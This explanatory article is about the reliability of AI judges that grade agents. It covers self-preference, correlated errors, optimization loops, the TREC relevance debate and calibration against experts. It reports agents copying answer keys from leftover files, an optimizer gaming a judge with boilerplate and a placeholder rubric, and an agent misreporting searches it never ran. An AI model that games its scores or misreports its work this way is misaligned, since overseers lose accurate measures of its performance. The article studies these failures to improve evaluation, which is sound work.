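A model that writes the best answers should rate them highest. If GPT-4 wrote the better summary in 80% of cases and chose its own in 80%, it could be grading accurately. To measure how much of the preference is bias, researchers need a source other than the model to establish which answer is better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers to separate legitimate self-preference, where the model's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate, because models that did better at a task also graded it more accurately. Harmful self-preference remained on questions the model had got wrong. Stronger models got fewer questions wrong but favored their own wrong answers more strongly. Having the judge reason at length before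 its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

Even when an AI judge votes for its own wrong answer, it may not be showing favoritism. If it couldn't solve the question, it may be choosing between the two answers roughly at random, and will sometimes pick its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by taking questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a rival's and replacing the judge's answer with another model's losing answer. If the judge votes for the substitute as often as it voted for its own answer, its original votes reflect confusion rather than favoritism.

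They applied the control to four earlier experiments, including Panickssery and colleagues' news summaries. About half the results lost their statistical significance. The paper's abstract and introduction explain its most striking figure, 89.6%, in incompatible ways, so the results for individual models are a better guide. These are for six sizes of the same model, Qwen 2.5, on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to an assistant:

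| Judge's size (parameters) | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over the vote for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model looks the most biased in the raw figures only because it chose almost at random, whoever had written the answer. The largest model chose worse answers less often, but it chose its own worse answers about twice as often as another model's (22.3% against roughly 10%). This fits the earlier finding that stronger models defend their mistakes more strongly. However, an answer on AlpacaEval counts as "worse" if at least two of three AI judges voted against it, so this part of the evidence includes no human verdict.

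Results for more recent judges are mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the scores ten judges gave their own work with the scores they gave others' work. Before any correction, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored their own work significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored theirs significantly lower. The other five showed no reliable difference. The researchers report that the apparent self-preference disappeared once they controlled for other influences.

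Human scores make the question easier to settle. A small experiment by Arize, which sells tools for testing agents, illustrates this. *Should I Use the Same LLM for My Eval as My Agent?* describes a film-recommendation agent that Arize built on four models and ran on 50 requests. Each model then graded all four versions, and each scored its own version 4 to 9 percentage points above the average of the others.

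The company then subtracted the score that people had given each version from the judges' scores. After this adjustment, GPT-4.1 was neutral toward its own work, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 were harsher on theirs by 7.4 and 5.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash still overrated its own version, by 37.1 points more than it overrated the others. Without the human scores, a team would have ranked GPT-4.1 as the most biased and Gemini second. Fifty requests are too few to establish how these models behave elsewhere.

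In one check, a judge from the agent's own model family was more accurate than two judges from other companies. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act, and uses GPT-5.4 as its judge. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 regrade about 520 responses from each of three models. GPT-5.5, a close relative of the judge, scored 52.6% under GPT-5.4, 51.2% under Claude Haiku and 55.2% under GLM-5, so the related judge hadn't inflated its score. On 277 responses that people had also labeled, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority 97.1% of the time, compared with 94.2% for GLM-5 and 87.7% for Claude Haiku.

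These studies suggest that some judges do have a self-preference, but a smaller one than early raw figures implied. It varies so much between models and tasks that a team can't rely on published results to know its own judge's bias. Krumdick and colleagues, who did have expert verdicts, found that judges wrongly passed their own answers more often than other models' answers, and that giving judges an expert reference narrowed the gap.

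### Grading a former pupil

A judge can also be related to an agent from a different maker. Developers often train a small model on examples written by a large one, because this is much cheaper than paying people. The small model, called the student, picks up some of the large model's habits. If the large model later serves as judge, it may favor the student for those habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names this problem and reports that each judge was clearly biased toward its own student.

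The bias was larger with smaller student models and on certain types of question. The paper describes it as hard to detect, especially when the grading is subjective, because there is then no right answer to check the grades against.

Suppose a security startup trains its agent on thousands of investigation reports written by a large commercial model. A customer wants an impartial judge and chooses that same model because the startup didn't make it. The agent's reports have the structure, tone and reasoning the judge would have used. The customer's precaution is sensible, but it may have led them to the least suitable judge available, and they can't find out unless the startup discloses its training data.

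*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one model family for grading, so that no system under test uses it. It warns that this may not remove the bias, because companies train their models on overlapping text.

### Making the same mistakes

Overlapping training can lead a judge to approve an agent's mistakes even when the judge doesn't favor any model's work. In the earlier echo-chamber example, a judge that treats any VPN address as harmless would approve the same mistake in a report written by an unrelated model.

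*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so when the models shared a developer or base architecture. The correlation was also higher among the more accurate models, which teams would naturally choose as judges.

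Some of that may come from the questions themselves. As the paper notes, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may prefer them for that reason. A judge that finds the agent's wrong answer convincing will pass it whatever the cause.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) connects this similarity to judging. Its judges scored about 8,700 answers from each of dozens of models. Its similarity measure also counts matching right answers and accounts for the models' confidence. Related research summarized in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favor models that behave like themselves, so self-preference is one case of a wider tendency.

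### Why adding judges may not help

Many teams respond to an unreliable judge by adding two more and taking the majority verdict. This works well if the judges err independently. If three such judges each wrongly pass 200 of 1,000 flawed reports, a majority would pass only about 104.

Now suppose that 150 of those reports wrongly treat a VPN address rented by an intruder as trustworthy, and that all three judges make the same mistake. Each judge still passes 200 reports, but only the other 50 are independent mistakes. A majority vote passes all 150 VPN reports and about 8 others, or about 158 in total. Adding more such judges would remove independent mistakes, but even a panel of ninety would unanimously pass the 150 VPN reports.

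Measured results look more like the second case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a cheaper kind of judge, called Jev, with three language models. On 92 verdicts about health answers that Jev got wrong, the language models made the same error 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if the errors were independent. Across several datasets, Jev made 84 high-confidence errors, and the median score of the three language models matched its wrong answer in 82 of them.

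Some of those 84 may be labeling errors, since four systems that confidently agree with each other and disagree with a human verdict are sometimes right. But the judges can be unanimous either because the label is wrong or because they share a mistake, so someone has to look at the case again to find out which.

DataRobot's team labeled 807 answers by hand to compare single judges with panels of three or five. The panels were no more accurate than the single judges, and both agreed with the human labels at most about 96% of the time. The company still recommends panels for important evaluations because they reduce random variation, a reasonable but more modest benefit. In *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5.4 alone matched the human labels 97.1% of the time, but a majority vote of the three judges matched them 94.6% of the time because the weaker judges sometimes outvoted GPT-5.4.

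Close agreement among AI judges can also hide disagreement among human experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes one Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Three AI judges from different companies gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The candidate had reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case. The strictest examiner thought the answer deserved "minimal credit" because of this omission. All three AI judges also noticed the omission, and they put the answer in the same middle tier. This is only one answer, and two of the examiners scored it higher than the AI judges did. But a team that saw only the AI judges' scores would have thought the answer was easy to grade.

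### The page the agent never opened

A judge that sees only the agent's account can pass bad work even if it has the right knowledge, has no bias and shares no errors with the agent. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example from a company with simulated e-mails, tickets and documents. The question was whether, on 2 March 2026, someone had created a page involving an employee named Jamie in Confluence, a tool for shared documents, and if not, which step had been missed.

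The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported that the page did not exist, when in fact it did and the agent had never opened it. Its answer was fluent and detailed. It cited a plausible video meeting and another Confluence page, and said that a colleague named Sam had created the relevant one.

Flynt gave the question and this answer to two judges, without an answer key or a record of the agent's searches. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date", though the only evidence for this was the agent's own claim.

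GroundEval scores agents with a program instead of a judge. For each question, the program compares the agent's trace with a list of places where a careful agent should look, and the agent's verdict with the correct one. The list for this question had eleven items. The agent scored 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its search. For questions about whether something exists, the search counts for 70% of the total, so the combined score was 0.191.

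Tenure, the company that publishes GroundEval's code, made the case more widely known in its post *LLM-as-Judge Became the Default for Agent Evaluation*. The post gives both judges' scores as 0.85 and says that judges of this kind compare an answer with the correct one. According to the paper, however, these two judges did not have the correct answer. The agent's conclusion was wrong, so a judge with the answer key would probably have failed it. The case is therefore good evidence against grading without a reference, but it doesn't show that judges with a reference would miss the same fault. Flynt also reports showing the judges only this one answer, so the case doesn't show how often they would make this mistake.

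Across the 39 questions of this type, the agent's answers averaged 0.359 when it could search the company's records and 0.487 when it had only the question. With so few questions, the difference may be due to chance. Still, access to the records didn't make the agent's answers more reliable. It did give the agent real documents to cite, and those citations helped make the Jamie answer look convincing.

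A judge given the trace could detect that the agent never opened the page, but someone would still have to specify that the page mattered. GroundEval drafts its list from a run of the agent, and a person then reviews it. If the agent never visits an important system during that run, the draft will omit it, and the reviewer has to notice the gap. The trace can also be incomplete, since it won't show information that the developers put directly into the agent's instructions.

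Checking an agent's answer against an answer key doesn't show whether the agent used evidence it shouldn't have. In one of Flynt's examples, the question is whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. An agent answers yes because it found a report dated 12 March. The customer was at risk, but the employee couldn't have read a report that didn't exist yet. Likewise, if the logs for the São Paulo alert include later entries that reveal the outcome, a judge that sees only the agent's report will pass it, whether or not the judge has the correct answer.

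## How can an agent's scores rise while its work gets worse?

An AI judge that passes some bad work can still show whether an agent is improving, as long as it always passes the same share of good work and the same share of bad. The score will be wrong, but it will rise and fall with the quality of the work. In practice those shares change, and a team that watches only the pass rate can't tell whether the agent has changed or the judge's errors have.

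### What goes into the pass rate

Suppose an AI judge reads every report a security agent writes, and a dashboard shows the share that passes. Let θ (theta) be the share of reports that experts would accept. The judge passes a share of these equal to its sensitivity, Se, so good reports that pass make up θ × Se of the total. Experts would reject the other 1 − θ. The judge catches a share of the bad reports equal to its specificity, Sp, and passes the rest, which adds (1 − θ)(1 − Sp). The pass rate p is the sum:

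p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

In January, experts would accept 60% of the reports. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, so the dashboard shows 69%. By June the agent is slightly worse, and its mistakes are more persuasive. For instance, it might now mention the VPN list in every report, whether or not it looked at the list. Experts would accept only 55% of the reports, but the judge's specificity has dropped to 0.50, so the dashboard shows about 75%.

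| Per 1,000 reports | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Experts would accept | 600 | 550 |
| Judge passes, of these | 570 | 523 |
| Experts would reject | 400 | 450 |
| Judge passes, of these | 120 | 225 |
| Total passed | 690 | 748 |

If the judge's error rates had stayed the same, the pass rate would have fallen to about 66%. The judge's lower specificity added nine points, which more than offset the decline and brought the June figure to 75%. The share of passed reports that were bad rose from 17% in January to 30% in June. A manager could easily take the June figure for good news, because the dashboard would also show 75% if the judge hadn't changed and experts now accepted 69% of the reports.

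A less accurate judge also makes the pass rate less responsive to changes in the quality of the work. With fixed error rates, a one-point change in θ moves the pass rate by Se + Sp − 1 points, which is 0.65 in January and 0.45 in June. A ten-point drop in θ would lower June's pass rate by only 4.5 points.

### What changes the judge's error rates

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on the work it grades, so they can change even when the judge stays the same. Tuning the agent to pass the judge changes them. Suppose developers let the agent write up to three versions of each report and submit the first one that the judge passes. The versions reach the same verdict and differ only in wording, so θ stays at 0.60. If the judge's decisions on the versions are independent, the probability that a bad report passes rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The overall pass rate rises from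 69% to 86%, although the agent's conclusions have not changed. The real rise would be smaller, because a judge that rejects one version will often reject the next for the same reason.

An unannounced update to the model behind a judge can also change the scores, a pitfall listed in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, show how much the choice of model can matter. They had four small open models decide whether passages of text were relevant to search queries, and compared the answers with human labels. On one set of queries, Llama marked 19% of all passages relevant when people had not, and marked 11% irrelevant when people had judged them relevant. For Gemma the figures were 38% and 4%. Replacing Llama with Gemma would have raised the share of passages marked relevant by about 26 points, with the same passages and queries.

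These models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the gap between large commercial models may be much smaller. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) tried one set of judging instructions on several models and found that DeepSeek V3 did about as well as GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse, and smaller models did worse still. The models' stated probabilities are little help in spotting errors. In Yu and colleagues' study, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly marked a passage relevant and 0.989 when it wrongly marked one relevant.

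An agent's style can change the error rates too. When Yu and colleagues had another model lengthen the passages without changing their meaning, the judges gave higher scores to passages they had first rated low. A model also checked that the meaning was the same, and it may have missed some new information in the longer versions. Still, an agent could gain points just by writing longer reports.

New types of case can raise the score even if the agent and the judge stay the same. Suppose experts would accept 60% of the agent's reports on login alerts and 60% of its reports on alerts from a newly installed cloud service. The judge passes 95% of the good reports of both kinds, but it catches 80% of the bad login reports and only 40% of the bad cloud reports. It therefore passes 65% of all login reports and 81% of all cloud reports. As cloud alerts grow from zero to half of the workload, the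 overall pass rate on the dashboard rises from 65% to 73%.

Finally, the experts' standard can change. A reviewer who has read fifty reports may notice that none of them mentions a phone call to the employee, and start rejecting reports for that reason. The share of reports that experts accept then falls, while the AI judge keeps applying the old rubric. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in 2024, after observing that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria partly by grading.

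### Loops that optimize against a judge

All of these changes can happen by accident, but they become more likely when software searches for whatever raises the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running optimization loops of this kind for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In each loop, one model did the task according to written instructions, and a second model, the optimizer, studied the failures and rewrote the instructions. The software then reran the task and kept the new instructions if the score was at least as high.

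One early optimization loop was supposed to improve an AI judge that rated software projects from 1 to 5. The optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the loop selected the placeholder.

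Suppose the reference ratings for four projects are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge's average error is 1.25 points. A program that rates every project 3 has a lower average error, 0.5 points, even though its ratings don't distinguish good projects from bad ones.

In an optimization loop for an agent that checked contracts for compliance, the answer key contained errors. Human reviewers had marked contract clauses as violations or not, and a program converted their feedback into labels. The program looked for a certain piece of text in each record and recorded no violation if the text was missing, even when the reviewer's comment described one. It therefore labeled an agreement compliant even though it lacked tax clauses required by law in that jurisdiction. The agent flagged the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the wrong label and counted this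 as a false alarm. The optimizer then treated the agent's correct answer as an error and deleted the tax rules from its instructions. The agent's score rose, but it became worse at finding missing tax clauses.

The wrong label would have lowered the agent's score by only a point on one case if it had been used once, but using it in the loop removed a skill the agent already had. This would affect every future contract with the same omission. Krumdick and colleagues found that a wrong reference is worse than none, which therefore matters even more when the scores guide changes to the agent.

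The optimizer also found a weakness that nobody had planted. One judge compared the agent's explanations with the reviewers' and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer told the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed paragraph full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at identifying defects. The compliance sets had at most 19 cases each, and no single set that small can produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different numbers of cases. That difference can't explain the whole rise, but the exact figures mean little.

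In early runs, some agents copied the expected answers from files left over from previous evaluations. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract questions. With the files removed and no tools available, agents with the same instructions scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). Wahi found the copying because one question was badly written. Its expected answer was that a full stop in a standard opening paragraph was a fatal violation, and the agents gave that answer even though they could not have reached it by reading the contract.

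Wahi now plants a question like this in each set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This detects leaked answers with little effort, but it wouldn't have exposed the paragraph of standard terms.

### Why a held-out set doesn't settle it

The usual way to guard against overfitting is to test the agent on cases the optimizer has never seen. Wahi held out 19 of the 100 contracts in the largest set. After one round of optimization, the score rose by 11.1 points on the other 81 and by 10.5 points on the held-out contracts. Wahi considers the similar gains good evidence that the improvement was general. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged set could move the result by one case.

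Even a larger held-out set would leave a problem, because an AI judge graded all these contracts, including the held-out ones. If the optimizer has learned what the judge scores highly, the agent will write the same way on new cases and score well there too. A held-out set shows whether a higher score carries over to new cases, but not whether the work has improved. To check that, someone other than the judge has to grade some of the new cases.

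Wahi's remedy is to take the final decision away from the AI judge. The optimizer can propose a change but can't apply it. Simple programs check each proposal first, for example by rejecting instructions that tell the agent to read files. Another model reviews the remaining proposals but can't overrule the programs' rejections. The software then reruns the test set and undoes any change that lowers the score. Wahi counts 13 rejected or reversed changes over roughly fifty rounds. The reviewing model had approved six of these, which then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

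The checks are sensible and take little effort, and the six reversals are a good reason not to rely on a model that only reads the proposed change. But the final check alone would have kept the paragraph of standard terms, because that change raised the score. The count of 13 also includes the empty rubric, which, according to another passage in the report, got past the automatic selection and was found only in a human audit.

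The report is one engineer's account, and its evidence is limited. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, each result comes from a single run, all the models belong to one family, and outsiders can't rerun the experiments because the systems are private. For code assessment, senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 projects, and a model tuned to match their ratings rated the rest. Wahi discloses all of this. The percentages shouldn't be generalized, but the report shows that each failure can happen and describes them in enough detail for other teams to look for the same faults.

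### The dispute over search results

Researchers who evaluate search engines have debated the same problem, using larger samples and human labels for comparison. Since 1991, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams submit search systems and people decide which of the retrieved documents are relevant. For a typical task, six contractors spend two to four weeks on these decisions. Other researchers can then reuse the decisions as an answer key for years.

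*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) recalls an early attempt to do without the contractors who judge which documents are relevant. In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues took the documents that competing systems had retrieved and labeled some of them as relevant at random. Scored against this answer key, the best systems looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained that the random key favored documents many systems had found, so it measured popularity, and very good systems lost credit for finding documents the others missed. In general, an answer key that comes from other systems measures how closely a system resembles them.

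Language models revived the idea because they can read a document and assess its relevance. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned early that such an evaluation could become circular. It considered two possible ways to avoid this. The judge might be too expensive to use as a search system, or it might have more knowledge than the systems it grades. The first fails if a search system uses the judge only to reorder a few documents that a cheaper method has already selected.

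At TREC in 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues compared human labels with those of UMBRELA, a language-model judge based on one that Microsoft developed for Bing. They ranked 75 entries by each set of labels and measured the match with Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of entries that the two rankings put in opposite orders:

tau = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs in opposite orders)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0 on average. Upadhyay and colleagues got 0.89, so the two rankings disagreed on only about one pair in 18. They also found that having people help with the judging didn't bring the results closer to those from fully human labels. They concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace human ones for comparing systems.

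Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that weak entries can inflate tau because they are easy to tell apart from the rest. Leaving out the bottom 15 lowered it only slightly, to about 0.84, which broadly confirms the original result. But researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. Among the 20 entries that people rated highest, tau was only 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs of entries. People ranked UMBRELA's top entry fifth, and UMBRELA ranked people's top entry sixth.

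Some drop in correlation at the top is unavoidable, because systems of nearly equal quality are hard to rank by any method. People had labeled only 27 of the 301 queries, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences may be noise. They also give no figure for how well two groups of people would agree about the top 20. Soboroff cites a 1998 experiment in which replacing one person's labels with another's made little difference to the ranking of systems, but that doesn't show how well people would agree about the best ones. The low correlation at the top is a good reason not to use UMBRELA to pick a winner, but by itself it doesn't show that UMBRELA is less reliable than a second group of people would be.

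### Entries with a judge inside

The stronger evidence comes from systems that use the judge's own method. Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo deliberately entered one. The system gathered the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs to decide the final order. This entry ranked fifth by UMBRELA's judgments and 28th by human judgments. The team achieved this with a similar published prompt, without needing UMBRELA's exact instructions.

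Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did something similar. They reordered every entry's results by UMBRELA's labels and ranked the entries again, once with UMBRELA's labels and once with the human labels.

| Entries compared | Tau, as submitted | Tau, after reordering by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
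| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

The tau of −0.40 comes from only five entries, or ten pairs, and the two rankings disagreed on seven of those pairs. Reordering every entry by the same labels also makes the entries more alike, which lowers tau even if the judge is no worse. The scores are clearer evidence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, twelve of the reordered entries scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. A researcher who saw only the scores from UMBRELA's labels would think there was almost nothing left to improve.

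People also found the reordered search results better, so it is reasonable for a developer to use the judge inside a system. A security team might likewise have its agent check each report against the judge's rubric before submitting it. The work may well improve, but the judge's score will rise by more than the work has improved, and the judge can no longer measure the difference.

### The answer key as a ceiling

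Soboroff objects more generally that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem", since both require deciding whether a document is relevant. If a model were the best judge of relevance, developers would use it as the search system. Once its labels become the answer key, no system can score higher than the model itself would. If a newer system finds a relevant document that the model marked irrelevant, this counts as a mistake, just as mislabeled cases lowered a flawless agent's score in the earlier examples. Soboroff therefore expects better models to score lower than the one that produced the key.

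Together with Clarke and Dietz's simulation, this means an AI-written answer key can underrate a system that is better than the judge and overrate one that copies the judge.

Soboroff accepts that human labels also impose a ceiling, but he prefers that ceiling because search engines exist to serve people and human performance is the standard researchers want to reach. The ceiling matters less for weaker systems, because a judge with moderate errors can still separate poor systems from decent ones. This fits the high correlation across all 75 entries. Upadhyay and colleagues' result is good evidence for using a judge this way, provided the systems don't contain the judge.

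As an exception, Soboroff allows a model to write or extend an answer key if it has information about the right answers that the systems under test lack, for example because developers trained it on human labels for the same queries. For the São Paulo login, a judge that can read the analyst's closed ticket has this advantage over the agent. The judge's verdict then rests on the analyst's phone call, which the agent can't reproduce by imitating the judge.

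### Answers that a system can guess

The advantage disappears if the agent can obtain or predict the answers. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with systems that search a document collection and write a report with citations. For each of 19 report requests, human assessors had read the relevant documents and written roughly 10 to 20 questions that a good report should answer. A judge running on Llama 3.3 70B then checked each report for the answers.

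The researchers built a system called Crucible that works in a similar way. It drafts its own list of questions, looks for sentences that answer them, and assembles these into a report. In one version, Crucible runs the judge's checks on each sentence and drops any that fail. In another, it receives the assessors' questions instead of its own. Crucible could reach near-perfect scores with this kind of inside knowledge.

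The researchers say that handing a system the exact questions is an extreme case, but Crucible sometimes guessed a question without help. For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it guessed the assessors' question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff, even though people had written the list of questions without AI assistance. Guessing should be easier when a model drafts the questions and people only filter them, as many teams now do to save time. Flynt's checklists for agents, which start from a recorded run and then go to a human reviewer, could have the same problem if another agent tends to search in the same places as the recorded one.

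This has since affected a larger evaluation. According to *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), ten of the systems in a TREC task on report writing used Crucible. When the researchers scored the entries with questions and a judge based on Llama, the same model that Crucible used, those ten received highly inflated scores, and the ranking moved further from the human one. Another version of the scoring method avoided the inflation. It used Claude, from a different model family, but it also tied its questions more explicitly to source documents, so the result doesn't show that switching model families is enough.

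Most of these experiments come from a small circle of researchers, and Dietz took part in both the UMBRELA simulation and the Crucible study. The results would be more convincing if a group that favors AI labels had reproduced them. The conference has begun to test the judges too, and TREC (2025) included a subtask in which the entries were automatic relevance judges. The organizers' own entry took a majority vote among several variants of UMBRELA, which would not remove any errors the variants share.

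## How is an AI judge calibrated against human experts?

A team can match an AI judge to its experts only if the experts largely agree with one another. Much of the work therefore comes before anyone adjusts the judge:

1. Experts examine real examples of the agent's work and explain why they would accept or reject them.
2. The team turns their reasons into a rubric.
3. Other experts use the rubric to label a set of cases independently.
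4. The team measures how well these experts agree.
5. The team rewrites any part of the rubric that the experts read differently, and they label again. The rubric then stays fixed.
6. The team adjusts the judge until it matches the labels on one part of the cases.
7. The team runs the judge once on the held-out cases and reports the result.

Two recent papers describe these steps in practice. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) explains how Forum AI, which builds AI judges, made one for answers about the news. *TAG* (Melamed, Zukerman and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Microsoft that check AI-written security rules before customers get them.

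### Getting reasons out of experts

An analyst asked what makes a good investigation might say that it should be thorough, which is too vague for a judge to apply. She will probably be more specific about a real example. If an agent's report closes the São Paulo alert because the address is on the VPN list, she might reject it because the agent never checked the laptop, and add that a registered laptop would have changed her mind. The team can write her reasons down as a rule.

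Forum AI's interviewers show senior experts AI-written answers and ask what they noticed, what they compared the answer with and what would have changed their verdict. Goldfarb and colleagues report several hundred hours of these interviews across several subjects. A small group then looks for recurring reasons, so that the rubric doesn't just reflect one person's opinions. Each rubric item has a fixed set of ratings and a space for the expert's reasons.

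The paper justifies this effort with older research on judgment. Studies since the 1950s have found that simple rules often beat experts who rely on an overall impression. Kahneman and Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable when the work has regular patterns and experts get feedback on their decisions. Security analysts get only some of that feedback, so a rubric based on their reasons can include their blind spots. Calibration would then pass those blind spots on to the judge.

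Most of the experts who label the cases should be people who didn't write the rubric. People who wrote the rubric know what they meant by each item, so their agreement is weak evidence that the wording is clear. In Forum AI's study, two experts who hadn't helped write the rubric labeled each case without seeing each other's verdicts, and a senior expert settled their disagreements.

Forum AI aims for agreement among its experts to reach an alpha of at least 0.67. If it falls short, senior colleagues review the disagreements and rewrite the unclear items. When competent people still differ over a clearly worded item, Forum AI asks a larger group to decide, by majority vote if necessary. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a single final label hides real ambiguity, and they plan to mark such cases in future.

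### Tuning the judge

Once the rubric is final, the team should change only the judge. Otherwise, the team could raise the agreement rate by redefining a category to fit the judge's mistakes. Forum AI's engineers start with the rubric item on which the judge agrees least with the experts, change how the judge handles it and rerun the labeled cases. A person reads the record of the judge's steps before interpreting the new score. The engineers stop when the judge agrees with the experts as much as the experts agree with each other, or when agreement stops improving. They use ordinary code for anything that needs no judgment, such as adding up scores.

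At Microsoft, Melamed and colleagues automate most of the tuning. Their agent writes rules that search security logs for a pattern of activity, and separate AI judges assess qualities such as whether a rule is useful and whether it works as described. For each quality, an expert marks a batch of rules as valid or not valid and explains why. Software then splits the labeled rules into training (60%), validation (20%) and test (20%) sets, each with the same share of rules marked not valid.

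The judge grades small batches of cases from the training set, using the majority vote from three runs. Another language model reads the cases where the judge and the expert disagreed, along with the expert's explanations, and rewrites the judge's instructions. After each pass through the training set, the software tries the new instructions on the validation set. It picks the version that performs best there and uses the test set only for the final measurement.

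A separate test set is necessary because the version that does best on the validation set may have done so partly by luck. But splitting the labels three ways makes each part small. With 200 labeled rules, the test set has 40, and if the expert rejects a fifth of all rules, only 8 of the 40 are rejections. If the judge wrongly accepted one more of those 8, its measured specificity would fall by 12.5 percentage points.

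### Matching the expert's rejections

Melamed and colleagues don't tune only for overall accuracy, because two judges with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. Suppose an expert accepts 80 of 100 rules and rejects 20:

| | Good rules accepted | Bad rules rejected | Agreement with the expert | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 90% | 10 |
| **Judge B** | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 26 |
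| **Judge C** | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 20 |

When several versions of the judge tie for the highest accuracy on the validation set, the software picks the one that accepts the fewest bad rules. A bad rule that passes goes to every customer, whereas the agent can rewrite a good rule that the judge rejected. If judges A and B both agreed with the expert 90% of the time, but A accepted ten bad rules and B only two, Microsoft would choose B.

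In the paper, the tuning model is also instructed to preserve the expert's overall pattern of decisions, which can conflict with strictness. Judge B rejects 26 rules, more than the expert did. Judge C rejects as many as the expert, but half of the rules it rejects are good. Matching the expert's rejection rate is therefore not enough, and the team has to compare verdicts case by case.

The paper describes a sensible method but doesn't show how well it worked, because it doesn't report how often the finished judges agree with the expert. In an experiment on 50 rules, the agent had to match each rule to a standard catalog of attack techniques. It produced acceptable answers for 80% of the rules with all its tests switched on, and the rate fell by 12 points without the judges' feedback. But the judges themselves were three of the five tests used to decide which answers were acceptable. Unsurprisingly,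 the agent did better on the judges' tests when it could use their feedback, and no expert checked whether the answers had improved.

The agent can also resubmit a rule about ten times after it fails a test, and each attempt gives a bad rule another chance to pass. An error rate measured on first drafts therefore doesn't apply to rules that passed after several attempts, so experts should label some of those too.

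### Forum AI's results on news answers

Goldfarb and colleagues tested one judge that sorts the sources cited in AI answers into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags state-controlled outlets. The experts designed a formula that turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100 for the whole answer. Another judge decides whether an answer is politically neutral and, if not, which way it leans.

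The paper reports the judges' results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a source type such as "scholarly", precision is the share of the judge's "scholarly" labels that are right, and recall is the share of scholarly sources that the judge labels "scholarly". The table gives averages weighted by how common each label is.

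| | Alpha between experts | Judge's F1 against the final labels | Test cases for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source type | 0.83 | 0.81 | 146 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 | 147 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 | 159 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 | 99 |

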